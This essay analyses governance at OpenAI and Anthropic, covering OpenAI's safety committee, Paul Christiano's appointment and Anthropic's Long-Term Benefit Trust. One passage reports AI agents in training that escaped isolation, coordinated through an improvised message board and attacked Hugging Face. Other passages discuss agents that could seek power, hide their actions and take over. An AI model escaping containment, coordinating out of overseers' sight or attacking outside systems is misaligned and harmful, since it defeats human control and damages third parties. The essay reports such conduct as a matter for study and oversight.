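In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, agreed not to object to the change only after OpenAI accepted conditions, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

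Under the memorandum, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of shares, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to create new shares that could vote on directors. In 80,000 Hours' November 2025 podcast interview *OpenAI*, host Rob Wiblin notes that two-thirds of the company's other investors can also remove a director but can't choose the replacement.

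The Foundation could therefore replace the company's entire board if it disliked how that board handled safety, but most of the directors it removed would also be Foundation directors. When Christiano joined, nine people sat on both boards, including Sam Altman and Bret Taylor, who chaired both. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

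The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Directors of public benefit corporations normally have to balance the two. An OpenAI director can therefore vote to hold back a profitable model for safety reasons without having to show that the delay is worth the cost to investors. Directors may still weigh profits on all other questions, so a lot depends on which decisions count as safety decisions, and OpenAI hasn't published a definition.

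### What the committee can do

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, before the restructuring, and Altman was a member until he stepped down later that year. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI had now promised a state official that the committee would have those powers, and that official could take the company to court.

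Executives still make the first decision on a release, under the Preparedness Framework. The committee can then require further safeguards or halt the release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Executives therefore can't secure a release just by showing that the model passed the company's own tests.

The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A power to approve gives a new minority member very different influence from a power to halt.

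Suppose the committee decides by majority, everyone attends, and Christiano's arrival takes it from four members to five. If halting a release requires a committee vote, it takes three votes at either size, so when Christiano favors a halt, only two of the original four members need to agree instead of three. If each of the four would independently support a halt with probability 0.1, his vote raises the chance of a halt from 0.4% to 5.2%. If the probability is 0.3, the chance rises from 8% to 35%.

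But suppose the company can't release a model until the committee approves it. Approval used to take three yes votes out of four, and now takes three out of five. If Christiano votes no, three of the original four members must still vote yes, as before he joined. So his vote wouldn't make any release harder to approve, and his influence would depend on persuading the others.

Outsiders can't tell which of these better describes how the committee works, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers.

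The committee is also less secure than the government's veto at U.S. Steel, which the company can't amend without the government's consent. The Foundation's board can change the committee's authority after giving California's attorney general advance notice. Removing the committee's power to halt releases would probably break the agreement, since OpenAI promised that the committee would keep it. Replacing the committee's members might have much the same effect, and the only protected seat is the chair's, which can't go to a director of the company.

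### Members, staff and information

In November 2025 the committee had four members. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led US Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive. Adam D'Angelo, who voted to fire Altman in 2023 and stayed on the board, runs Poe, a chatbot service that Wiblin describes as a major OpenAI customer. Wiblin thought the four were a fairly good group, with complementary skills and nobody known to be either very worried about safety or dismissive of it. If all four are still on the committee, Christiano is its fifth member.

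Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about AI safety and security. The other three got the same information by sitting on the company's board. This is a better guarantee than most observers have, but it covers only what managers send to the board. It wouldn't have helped in 2023, when OpenAI's directors complained that managers hadn't told the board about some matters.

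Part-time directors need staff of their own to find out more than managers volunteer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but still had no chief executive.

Neither cost nor law explains this. The Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. The company must also provide it with employees, research and access to models for free, and if the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee may already be using the company's safety researchers without having announced it. That would be better than nothing, but those researchers would be checking their own bosses' decisions.

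Taylor may see the Foundation's job differently. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, when asked whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer suggests that he wasn't planning to build a separate team of safety researchers, though it doesn't prove that he thinks the Foundation has no duty to oversee them.

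### What the committee did before Christiano joined

When O'Brien asked in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer, citing confidentiality. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also asked many other times for more information before its final review, which had delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back.

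This is the clearest evidence in the OpenAI cases that directors responsible for safety changed what the company did. It also fits the pattern in the Israeli board minutes, where directors seldom refused a proposal but often asked for more information first. But Kolter's testimony, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, gives few details, so the delays might have lasted days or months. The lack of pushback might mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

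The Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026 is harder to reconcile with effective oversight. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's technical report, press coverage and an outside investigation. In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet. Agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another began communicating through an improvised message board. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and about 700 agents then took part in the attack. It took OpenAI another week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

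Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is sensible but comes after the damage. Not For Private Gain treats the episode as a sign of weak oversight. It is equally possible that staff didn't recognize what they were seeing, so they had nothing alarming to report. Either way, a committee with its own technical staff would have had a better chance of spotting the pattern.

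### Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced on September 9, 2026, that Christiano was joining its board and the safety committee. He would also attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. This gives him one vote in eleven on the Foundation's board, probably one in five on the committee, and none on the company's board.

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is still a senior adviser there but will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government has therefore lost an experienced evaluator's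 help with the work he knew best, and that loss has to be weighed against any benefit of his seat at OpenAI.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. Kolter was one, and OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name the second. In September, Not For Private Gain complained that it hadn't.

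The two states therefore deserve much of the credit for the vacancy, but they didn't choose Christiano. In July, OpenAI had added two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both men run companies that are OpenAI customers. A third executive would also have met the requirement if he or she stayed off the company's board. OpenAI instead picked Christiano, who thought the whole industry was behaving too dangerously. It probably wanted both his advice and, after a bad summer, the benefit of his reputation.

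In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he accepted the seat because he thought there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and because he thought neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano's argument starts with automated AI research. OpenAI had predicted that its models might be able to do all AI research within 18 months, and he thought it could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers would then improve the methods for training their successors, which would be even better researchers. Diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power might slow this down. If they didn't, he wrote, algorithms could improve more in six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the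 design behind today's language models.

He also worried about companies training AI agents by rewarding them for getting results. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power and hide what it had done if that earned more reward, and he thought recent incidents had shown that the danger wasn't just theoretical. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these numbers were only a rough guide to how big he thought the problem was.

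Christiano believed governments would have to coordinate to make the risk acceptable. But he thought a single developer could do a lot by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and publishing evidence about the dangers. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

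### Five events in three months

OpenAI made several cautious decisions in the second half of 2026, but the dates and the public record don't support crediting Christiano with them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What is publicly known of the committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it is slowing its training of new models | Oversight of the Hugging Face investigation; no known role in the slowdown |
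| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | It could have halted the release; no published decision or reasons |
| September 28 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | No known request; OpenAI cites its researchers' concerns |
| October 9 | OpenAI announces that it has fired three safety researchers | The three address a letter to it, among others; no known public reply |
| November 16 | Christiano calls for labs to stop improving their training algorithms | None; he speaks as a private citizen |

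Christiano joined on September 9, after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on August 28, so he had no official part in the August slowdown, the most disruptive of these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic was also slowing some releases and that neither company was stopping. Several labs had just reported cybersecurity incidents, which is enough to explain a general turn toward caution.

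The committee's reasoning would be most interesting on the decision to release GPT-6 Astra. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to update its rules before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had classed Astra as critical for cybersecurity without updating them. The company was working out safeguards for the model, such as restricted network access and extra monitoring, as it went along.

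*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a TechCrunch report published in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026), describes the committee as having the final say over releases such as Astra. It adds that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the recent incidents. The committee presumably approved the model or decided not to stop it. It may have had good reasons and may have demanded some of the safeguards, but it hasn't explained its decision.

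OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after Christiano joined the safety committee, so this decision is the most likely place to find his influence. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it also had an obvious reason to look responsible.

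OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it neither requires nor rules out action by the committee. Kolter had testified that the committee's questions sometimes delayed a model without any formal request, and outsiders could mistake such a delay for the researchers' own decision. Christiano might have asked such a question, or he might only have been reading his first set of papers.

The firing of three safety researchers raises a different problem for the committee. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers wrote in their letter that they feared the company's messages about the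 dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The committee should care about that fear, whoever is right about the dismissals. It has no known staff, so it depends on employees to tell it what managers leave out, as Toner did in 2023. Employees will be less willing to call a director if they think raising a concern in the wrong way could get them fired. The committee could ask to see the evidence against the three or set up a protected channel for staff, and it may have done either in private. To do either, it would first have to decide that the treatment of safety researchers falls under "safety and security", and OpenAI's executives might disagree.

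### Has the seat softened his public voice?

Christiano's appointment divided AI safety researchers. His critics argued that AI companies had already captured much of the safety movement, and that a respected name on the board would help OpenAI more than anyone else. One former OpenAI researcher wrote that association with the company had led safety researchers, including the writer, to act with less integrity. Readers in the same online discussion thought Christiano had softened his statement because he was now a director.

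Others asked how willing he would be to speak out if things went wrong. He confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021, which barred him from disparaging the company, and that he hadn't said so publicly before. He also said he had no OpenAI shares. A reader who had been concerned about the agreement found his explanation reasonable.

Christiano's defenders replied that some people should join powerful institutions and reason with them, even if that means giving up their public voice, while others stay independent. One reader thought his statement was unusually stark for him. He might have written something harsher as an outsider, but he had still said publicly that the company he was joining was not on track to keep the risk acceptable.

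Since then, he has become more outspoken about the industry. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of AI taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time if development didn't slow. The September figure was 4%, but that was a written estimate, and the later one is a rough remark about a slightly different question.

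Christiano also said labs should stop improving training algorithms that others could easily steal, work that OpenAI presumably regards as essential. "I think they should stop that right now," he said. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Few directors would say that in public about an organization they help to govern. The prediction that a board seat would keep him quiet about the dangers of AI looks wrong so far.

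Christiano's seat seems to limit what he can say about specific decisions. He stressed that he wasn't reporting the board's views, and he didn't say where anyone at either company stood on a pause. Before he joined, he could have called the release of GPT-6 Astra reckless, or defended it, on the public evidence. If he now wants to criticize a release that his own committee has allowed, he may have to keep quiet or resign. The public still gets his general warnings but has probably lost an independent judge of OpenAI's particular choices. In return, it has someone on the committee who can review evidence that isn't public, if OpenAI shows it to him.

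Whether that was a good trade depends mostly on what he can achieve in private. He acknowledged that few people shared his view of algorithmic research, and said that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. This implies that he hadn't yet persuaded his colleagues, but two months is a short time to change the strategy of a company this size.

OpenAI gained some credibility as soon as it announced Paul Christiano's appointment, but he needs time to have any effect. His reputation also gives him leverage, because his resignation would now be very embarrassing for the company. He would lose much of that reputation if he stayed through a series of decisions that outsiders found indefensible and never explained why he stayed.

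### Will part-time directors use the power?

Wiblin worried that the committee's members would need "a lot of intestinal fortitude" to block a model when enormous sums depended on it and Microsoft and other investors were watching. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who monitors OpenAI's restructuring, agreed on Wiblin's podcast that the committee's effectiveness would depend on the people on it. He thought leaving the job to "four volunteer corporate directors" without staff would be "a big failure mode". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that the new commitments could be "a really big deal" or just "words on paper".

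Whitmer and Calvin are also among the people behind Not For Private Gain, so its later doubts about the committee aren't independent of theirs. But they have been fair to the committee, and called its delay of two models encouraging.

Those delays partly answer Wiblin's question by showing that the members will make executives wait, but not that they would keep a finished flagship model off the market for months while a competitor released its own. The board's failure to keep Altman out in 2023 might make anyone on the committee hesitate, including D'Angelo, who was on the board at the time. But a delay that OpenAI's own safety researchers had asked for would be much less likely to set off a staff revolt than Altman's firing was.

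The committee can also impose conditions short of a halt, such as limiting a release to selected customers or requiring more monitoring. Executives will find these conditions much easier to accept than a flat no, and directors will find them easier to impose. Technical knowledge matters most for decisions like these, because a director has to know which safeguard would reduce the danger.

This is probably the best argument for Christiano's seat. Until he arrived, Kolter was the committee's only AI researcher, and colleagues who couldn't check a technical objection themselves could put it down to one professor's caution. Two specialists who agree are harder to dismiss. (If they disagree, the others may feel free to side with whichever of them favors the release.)

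### Dangers that come before a release

A committee that reviews models just before release will miss anything that goes wrong earlier. OpenAI had not yet released the models that attacked Hugging Face. In the scenario Christiano fears most, automated researchers inside the company could improve themselves for months without OpenAI selling access to any of them. The clearest power of the committee he joined is to halt releases, but that power does not apply to models the company only uses internally.

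The committee's other powers might cover training and internal testing, since it oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment" and development naturally includes both. Wiblin thought the committee could probably block a training run it considered dangerous. Whitmer argued that it may get to decide what counts as a safety matter. If they are right, the committee could require OpenAI to ask permission before restarting a large training run or letting a new model do research unsupervised. No public record shows that it has tried to impose such a requirement.

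OpenAI's written rules are also weaker for models it uses internally. Its Preparedness Framework covers these models but is voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking this framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, it applies mostly to models that outsiders can use. A committee member who objects to how OpenAI uses a model internally would therefore find it harder to point to a binding rule that the company had broken.

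Christiano also saw a security risk in halting late. He told Patel that if a lab built an extremely powerful model and then delayed it for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of someone stealing the model or the methods behind it. A less scrupulous rival could then carry on while the lab waited. He would rather stop improving the algorithms now, until the labs can protect them, which he thought would take months, possibly a year.

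Plenty of people at OpenAI would disagree, because a pause of that length would be expensive and competitors who ignored it would catch up. But if Christiano is right, the committee would have to act while a model is still in training, when nobody yet knows exactly what it can do and there is no release to block. The committee would have to follow training much more closely than a few part-time directors can between meetings, and it would need a clear right to intervene before a model is finished. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the wording of the committee's contract, which would show whether the committee has that right.

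## Anthropic: from one trust-appointed director to a majority

Paul Christiano, who later joined OpenAI's safety committee, became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors. It had one director on the board in 2024 and four out of seven by April 2026, so Anthropic is probably the best case for comparing a minority with a majority chosen by the same body. But the majority lasted less than seven weeks, ending when one of the four resigned.

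### How the Trust works

Anthropic first wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. They settled on a purpose trust, which serves a stated goal instead of named beneficiaries. The trust's goal matches Anthropic's public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

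The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove certain directors but has no economic value and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. Anthropic justified this in 2023 by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people outside it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company, but the public can't, and AI might affect the public enormously. As a shareholder with no interest in the share price, the Trust was supposed to hold directors accountable on the public's behalf.

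Anthropic phased in the Trust's power over time and as the company raised more money, with the Trust due to appoint a majority of the board within four years. The company reasoned that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and that a gradual start would leave time to fix mistakes.

Most changes to the arrangement need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. However, a "failsafe" lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others, which is a fair reason for having a way to change it. But the failsafe also means the trustees could lose their powers if they anger enough of the other owners.

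### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Besides Christiano, the first group included Jason Matheny, who ran the policy research institute RAND, and Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, which supports effective altruism projects. The other two, Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, each ran a global health organization.

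Only Shah, now the chair, was still on the trust in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists three newer trustees: Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. All three are used to weighing evidence or advising governments, but unlike Christiano, none is known for AI safety research.

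The Trust's fifth position had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment as a trustee only that January.

### From one director to four, and back to three

The Trust's first director, Jay Kreps, joined in 2024. Reed Hastings followed in 2025 and Chris Liddell in early 2026. Anthropic didn't say who had elected Liddell when it announced his appointment, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the Trust. On April 14, 2026, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority of the board.

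| Director in April 2026 | Elected by | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | Co-founder and president |
| Yasmin Razavi | Outside investors with preferred shares | Venture capitalist |
| Jay Kreps | The Trust | Co-founder of Confluent, a data software company |
| Reed Hastings | The Trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
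| Chris Liddell | The Trust | Former corporate finance chief and Trump White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

In 2024, Kreps was the only director appointed by the Trust, so the other directors could outvote him every time. But his seat was more secure than Karnofsky's or Toner's had been at OpenAI, because only the Trust could remove him. His colleagues also knew that the Trust would soon appoint more directors, which gave them a reason to take him seriously, much as the threat of another election can make a board listen to an activist nominee. It is unknown whether Kreps ever used this position to argue about safety.

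Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The Trust still hadn't replaced him on October 7. That left three Trust directors and three others, and Dario Amodei would break ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. So for at least four months the Trust didn't have the board majority it had a right to.

Even with all four Trust seats filled, the majority is fragile. Suppose the board votes on whether to delay a model, the other three directors oppose the delay, and each Trust director independently supports it with probability 0.8. The delay passes only if all four agree, which happens 41% of the time. If one of the four seats is empty, the Trust's directors can at best tie the vote, and the chief executive then decides.

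More resignations like Kreps's wouldn't be surprising. The Trust has mostly chosen people who run or have run large companies, and Anthropic sells to or competes with more industries every year.

### What the founders gained in the prospectus

Anthropic's founders secured their own share of control when the company went public in November 2026. According to its October prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders would receive a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, so the founders can decide the other three, including the seat that outside investors used to fill.

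The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven founders had about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a charitable holding of 846.8 million shares was about 5% of the company. These figures imply that the founders together owned roughly 10%. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

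If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust should eventually become more powerful than the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board.

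For now, the founders may be able to overrule the Trust if employees vote with them, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic planned to issue its employees a separate class of stock with voting rights only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could help defeat the Trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

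The Trust's right to elect most of the board also comes "with additional approval requirements for one seat" (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). If that seat is one of the Trust's four and somebody else can reject its candidate, the Trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

### Which decisions have to reach the board

A board majority has little control over model releases if executives can make them without asking the board. Anthropic describes its release process in the prospectus. Before each release, an internal group called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this process.

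That description does not require the board to approve a release or a training run. The exception is still that the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report that rests mainly on marginal risk.

The Trust's own powers are narrower still. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise executives, and their old right to be notified applied to actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The clearest example is its right to approve some Risk Reports, which it would have whether its directors held one seat or four.

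In October 2026 the safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust appointees. This is an advantage over a lone director, since no executive sits on the committee to soften its questions. But Sharma says only that the committee "helps oversee" safety, whereas OpenAI's committee has explicit authority to halt a release. Neither member is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he should be used to asking whether the evidence is good enough to sell a product and to hearing that it isn't.

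Any director who wanted a long delay would also have to consider its cost. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The cash would probably carry the company through a pause of a few months, but the commitments would make the pause very expensive. Sharma recommends that boards have the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. This is sensible because a board that first learns the cost during an emergency will be tempted to decide that the emergency is less serious than it is.

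### Did the majority change anything?

The Trust's directors are not known to have changed a model release, the safety policy or a Risk Report, either as a minority or as a majority. This is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem, because Anthropic doesn't publish its board minutes and the full majority existed for only a few weeks before Kreps left. A board that meets every month or two might have met once in that time.

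By August 2026, when Anthropic was slowing some of its releases, the Trust's directors were back to half the board. They might have argued for the slowdown, but they couldn't have forced it on the other three directors.

The Trust's directors had their clearest power over a decision about control of the company. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' special share. Under Delaware law, such a charter change also needs the board's approval. The Trust's four directors could have voted the plan down if its empty seat had been filled by then. With the seat still empty, three votes against would have produced a tie, which Amodei could hardly have broken because he stood to benefit.

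The plan went ahead, so the Trust's directors evidently didn't unite against it. They may have thought it was good for safety. Without the founders' share, ordinary investors would have elected three directors, and those investors would probably have cared more about next quarter's revenue than the founders do. If the founders' votes count toward the failsafe, the founders could also stop investors from using it to weaken the Trust. But the same share makes it easier for the founders, whose decisions the directors oversee, to overrule the Trust.

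The Trust has also gained a way to speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five aims, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the Trust. Anthropic plans to publish a report every year. Trustees could use the commentary to object publicly to a release, which OpenAI's committee members can't easily do. Because Anthropic publishes the report about its own progress, outsiders would learn little from a mild commentary but a lot from a harsh one.

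### How independent are the trustees?

The case for the Trust begins with its members' lack of a financial stake in Anthropic. Unlike most people who elect directors, the trustees don't get richer when the company releases a profitable model early, and they can replace a director who seems to care only about growth. The Trust isn't known to have removed anyone, but the possibility gives directors some reason to keep the public in mind. Anthropic describes the result as "impartial oversight". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, makes a similar case, but the lawyers who wrote it also helped the company design the arrangement.

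Critics reply that Anthropic's founders, whom the Trust oversees, helped pick the first trustees. Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help to preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Four of the five original trustees have since left, so the founders' direct influence has faded. But a group that elects its own members tends to choose people it agrees with, and one-year terms make it easy for the other trustees to drop a difficult colleague.

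A trustee who owns no Anthropic shares can still acquire a large financial interest by going to work for the company. Cuéllar was a trustee in April, when the Trust appointed Narasimhan, and he left four months later for a senior job at Anthropic. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, and he may not have been thinking about one in April. A rule that made trustees wait a few years before taking such a job would deal with the problem, but it would also put off some good candidates.

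Oddly, the Trust's power gives executives more say in board matters. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement to have independent directors on its nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She can't choose the Trust's directors, but independent directors would ordinarily do the committee's work without her.

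Critics had long complained that outsiders could not read the Trust's terms. In early October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, along with a separate voting agreement that might oblige the Trust to pick directors in particular ways. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's stock market listing led it to file the trust agreement with its prospectus, which answers much of the complaint.

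The agreement also lets the voting trustees, the company and the founders' group sue if the trustees or the company ignore its terms. Other shareholders can sue only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and they must stay above 10% until the case ends. Before the listing, Reuters expected Anthropic to be worth about $1.5 trillion. A tenth of that is $150 billion, although a 10% voting stake would cost less because some of the company's shares don't vote. A few giant fund managers could reach the threshold together, but ordinary investors have no realistic chance. Members of the public, for whose benefit the Trust exists, have no right to sue under it.

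### Directors known for business more than safety

Mowshowitz mainly objects that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Its choice of directors supports him. None of the four made a career in AI safety, and three had run large technology or drug companies. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment and the new majority, it talked mostly about medicine.

Anthropic has never promised that the Trust would appoint safety specialists, however. In the April announcement, Shah described the Trust's job as appointing directors who will make sure the company "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". He praised Narasimhan for "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". The company has also said it doesn't expect the Trust to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy, but to concentrate on extreme events, for example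 by making sure executives have reasons to test models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first.

This has some merit. The other directors and investors may listen more readily to a former Netflix chief who wants to delay a product than to a researcher who has wanted to delay every product. Experienced executives also know how managers present bad news to a board. But someone must still recognize an extreme event in time, and Anthropic's directors depend on executives and staff to explain what a model can do. Christiano could have questioned those explanations himself. Since he left the Trust, neither its trustees nor the directors it elects have included anyone with comparable experience in AI safety research.

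The directors might also have to oppose the company's basic plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that the core of its business is using AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. It also made clear that it won't slow the frontier of AI development on its own. A director who thought automated research was becoming too dangerous would be asking the board to abandon the plan Anthropic had just presented to the stock market. A Trust majority could legally do that, but four directors would have to agree that the danger was worse than falling behind.
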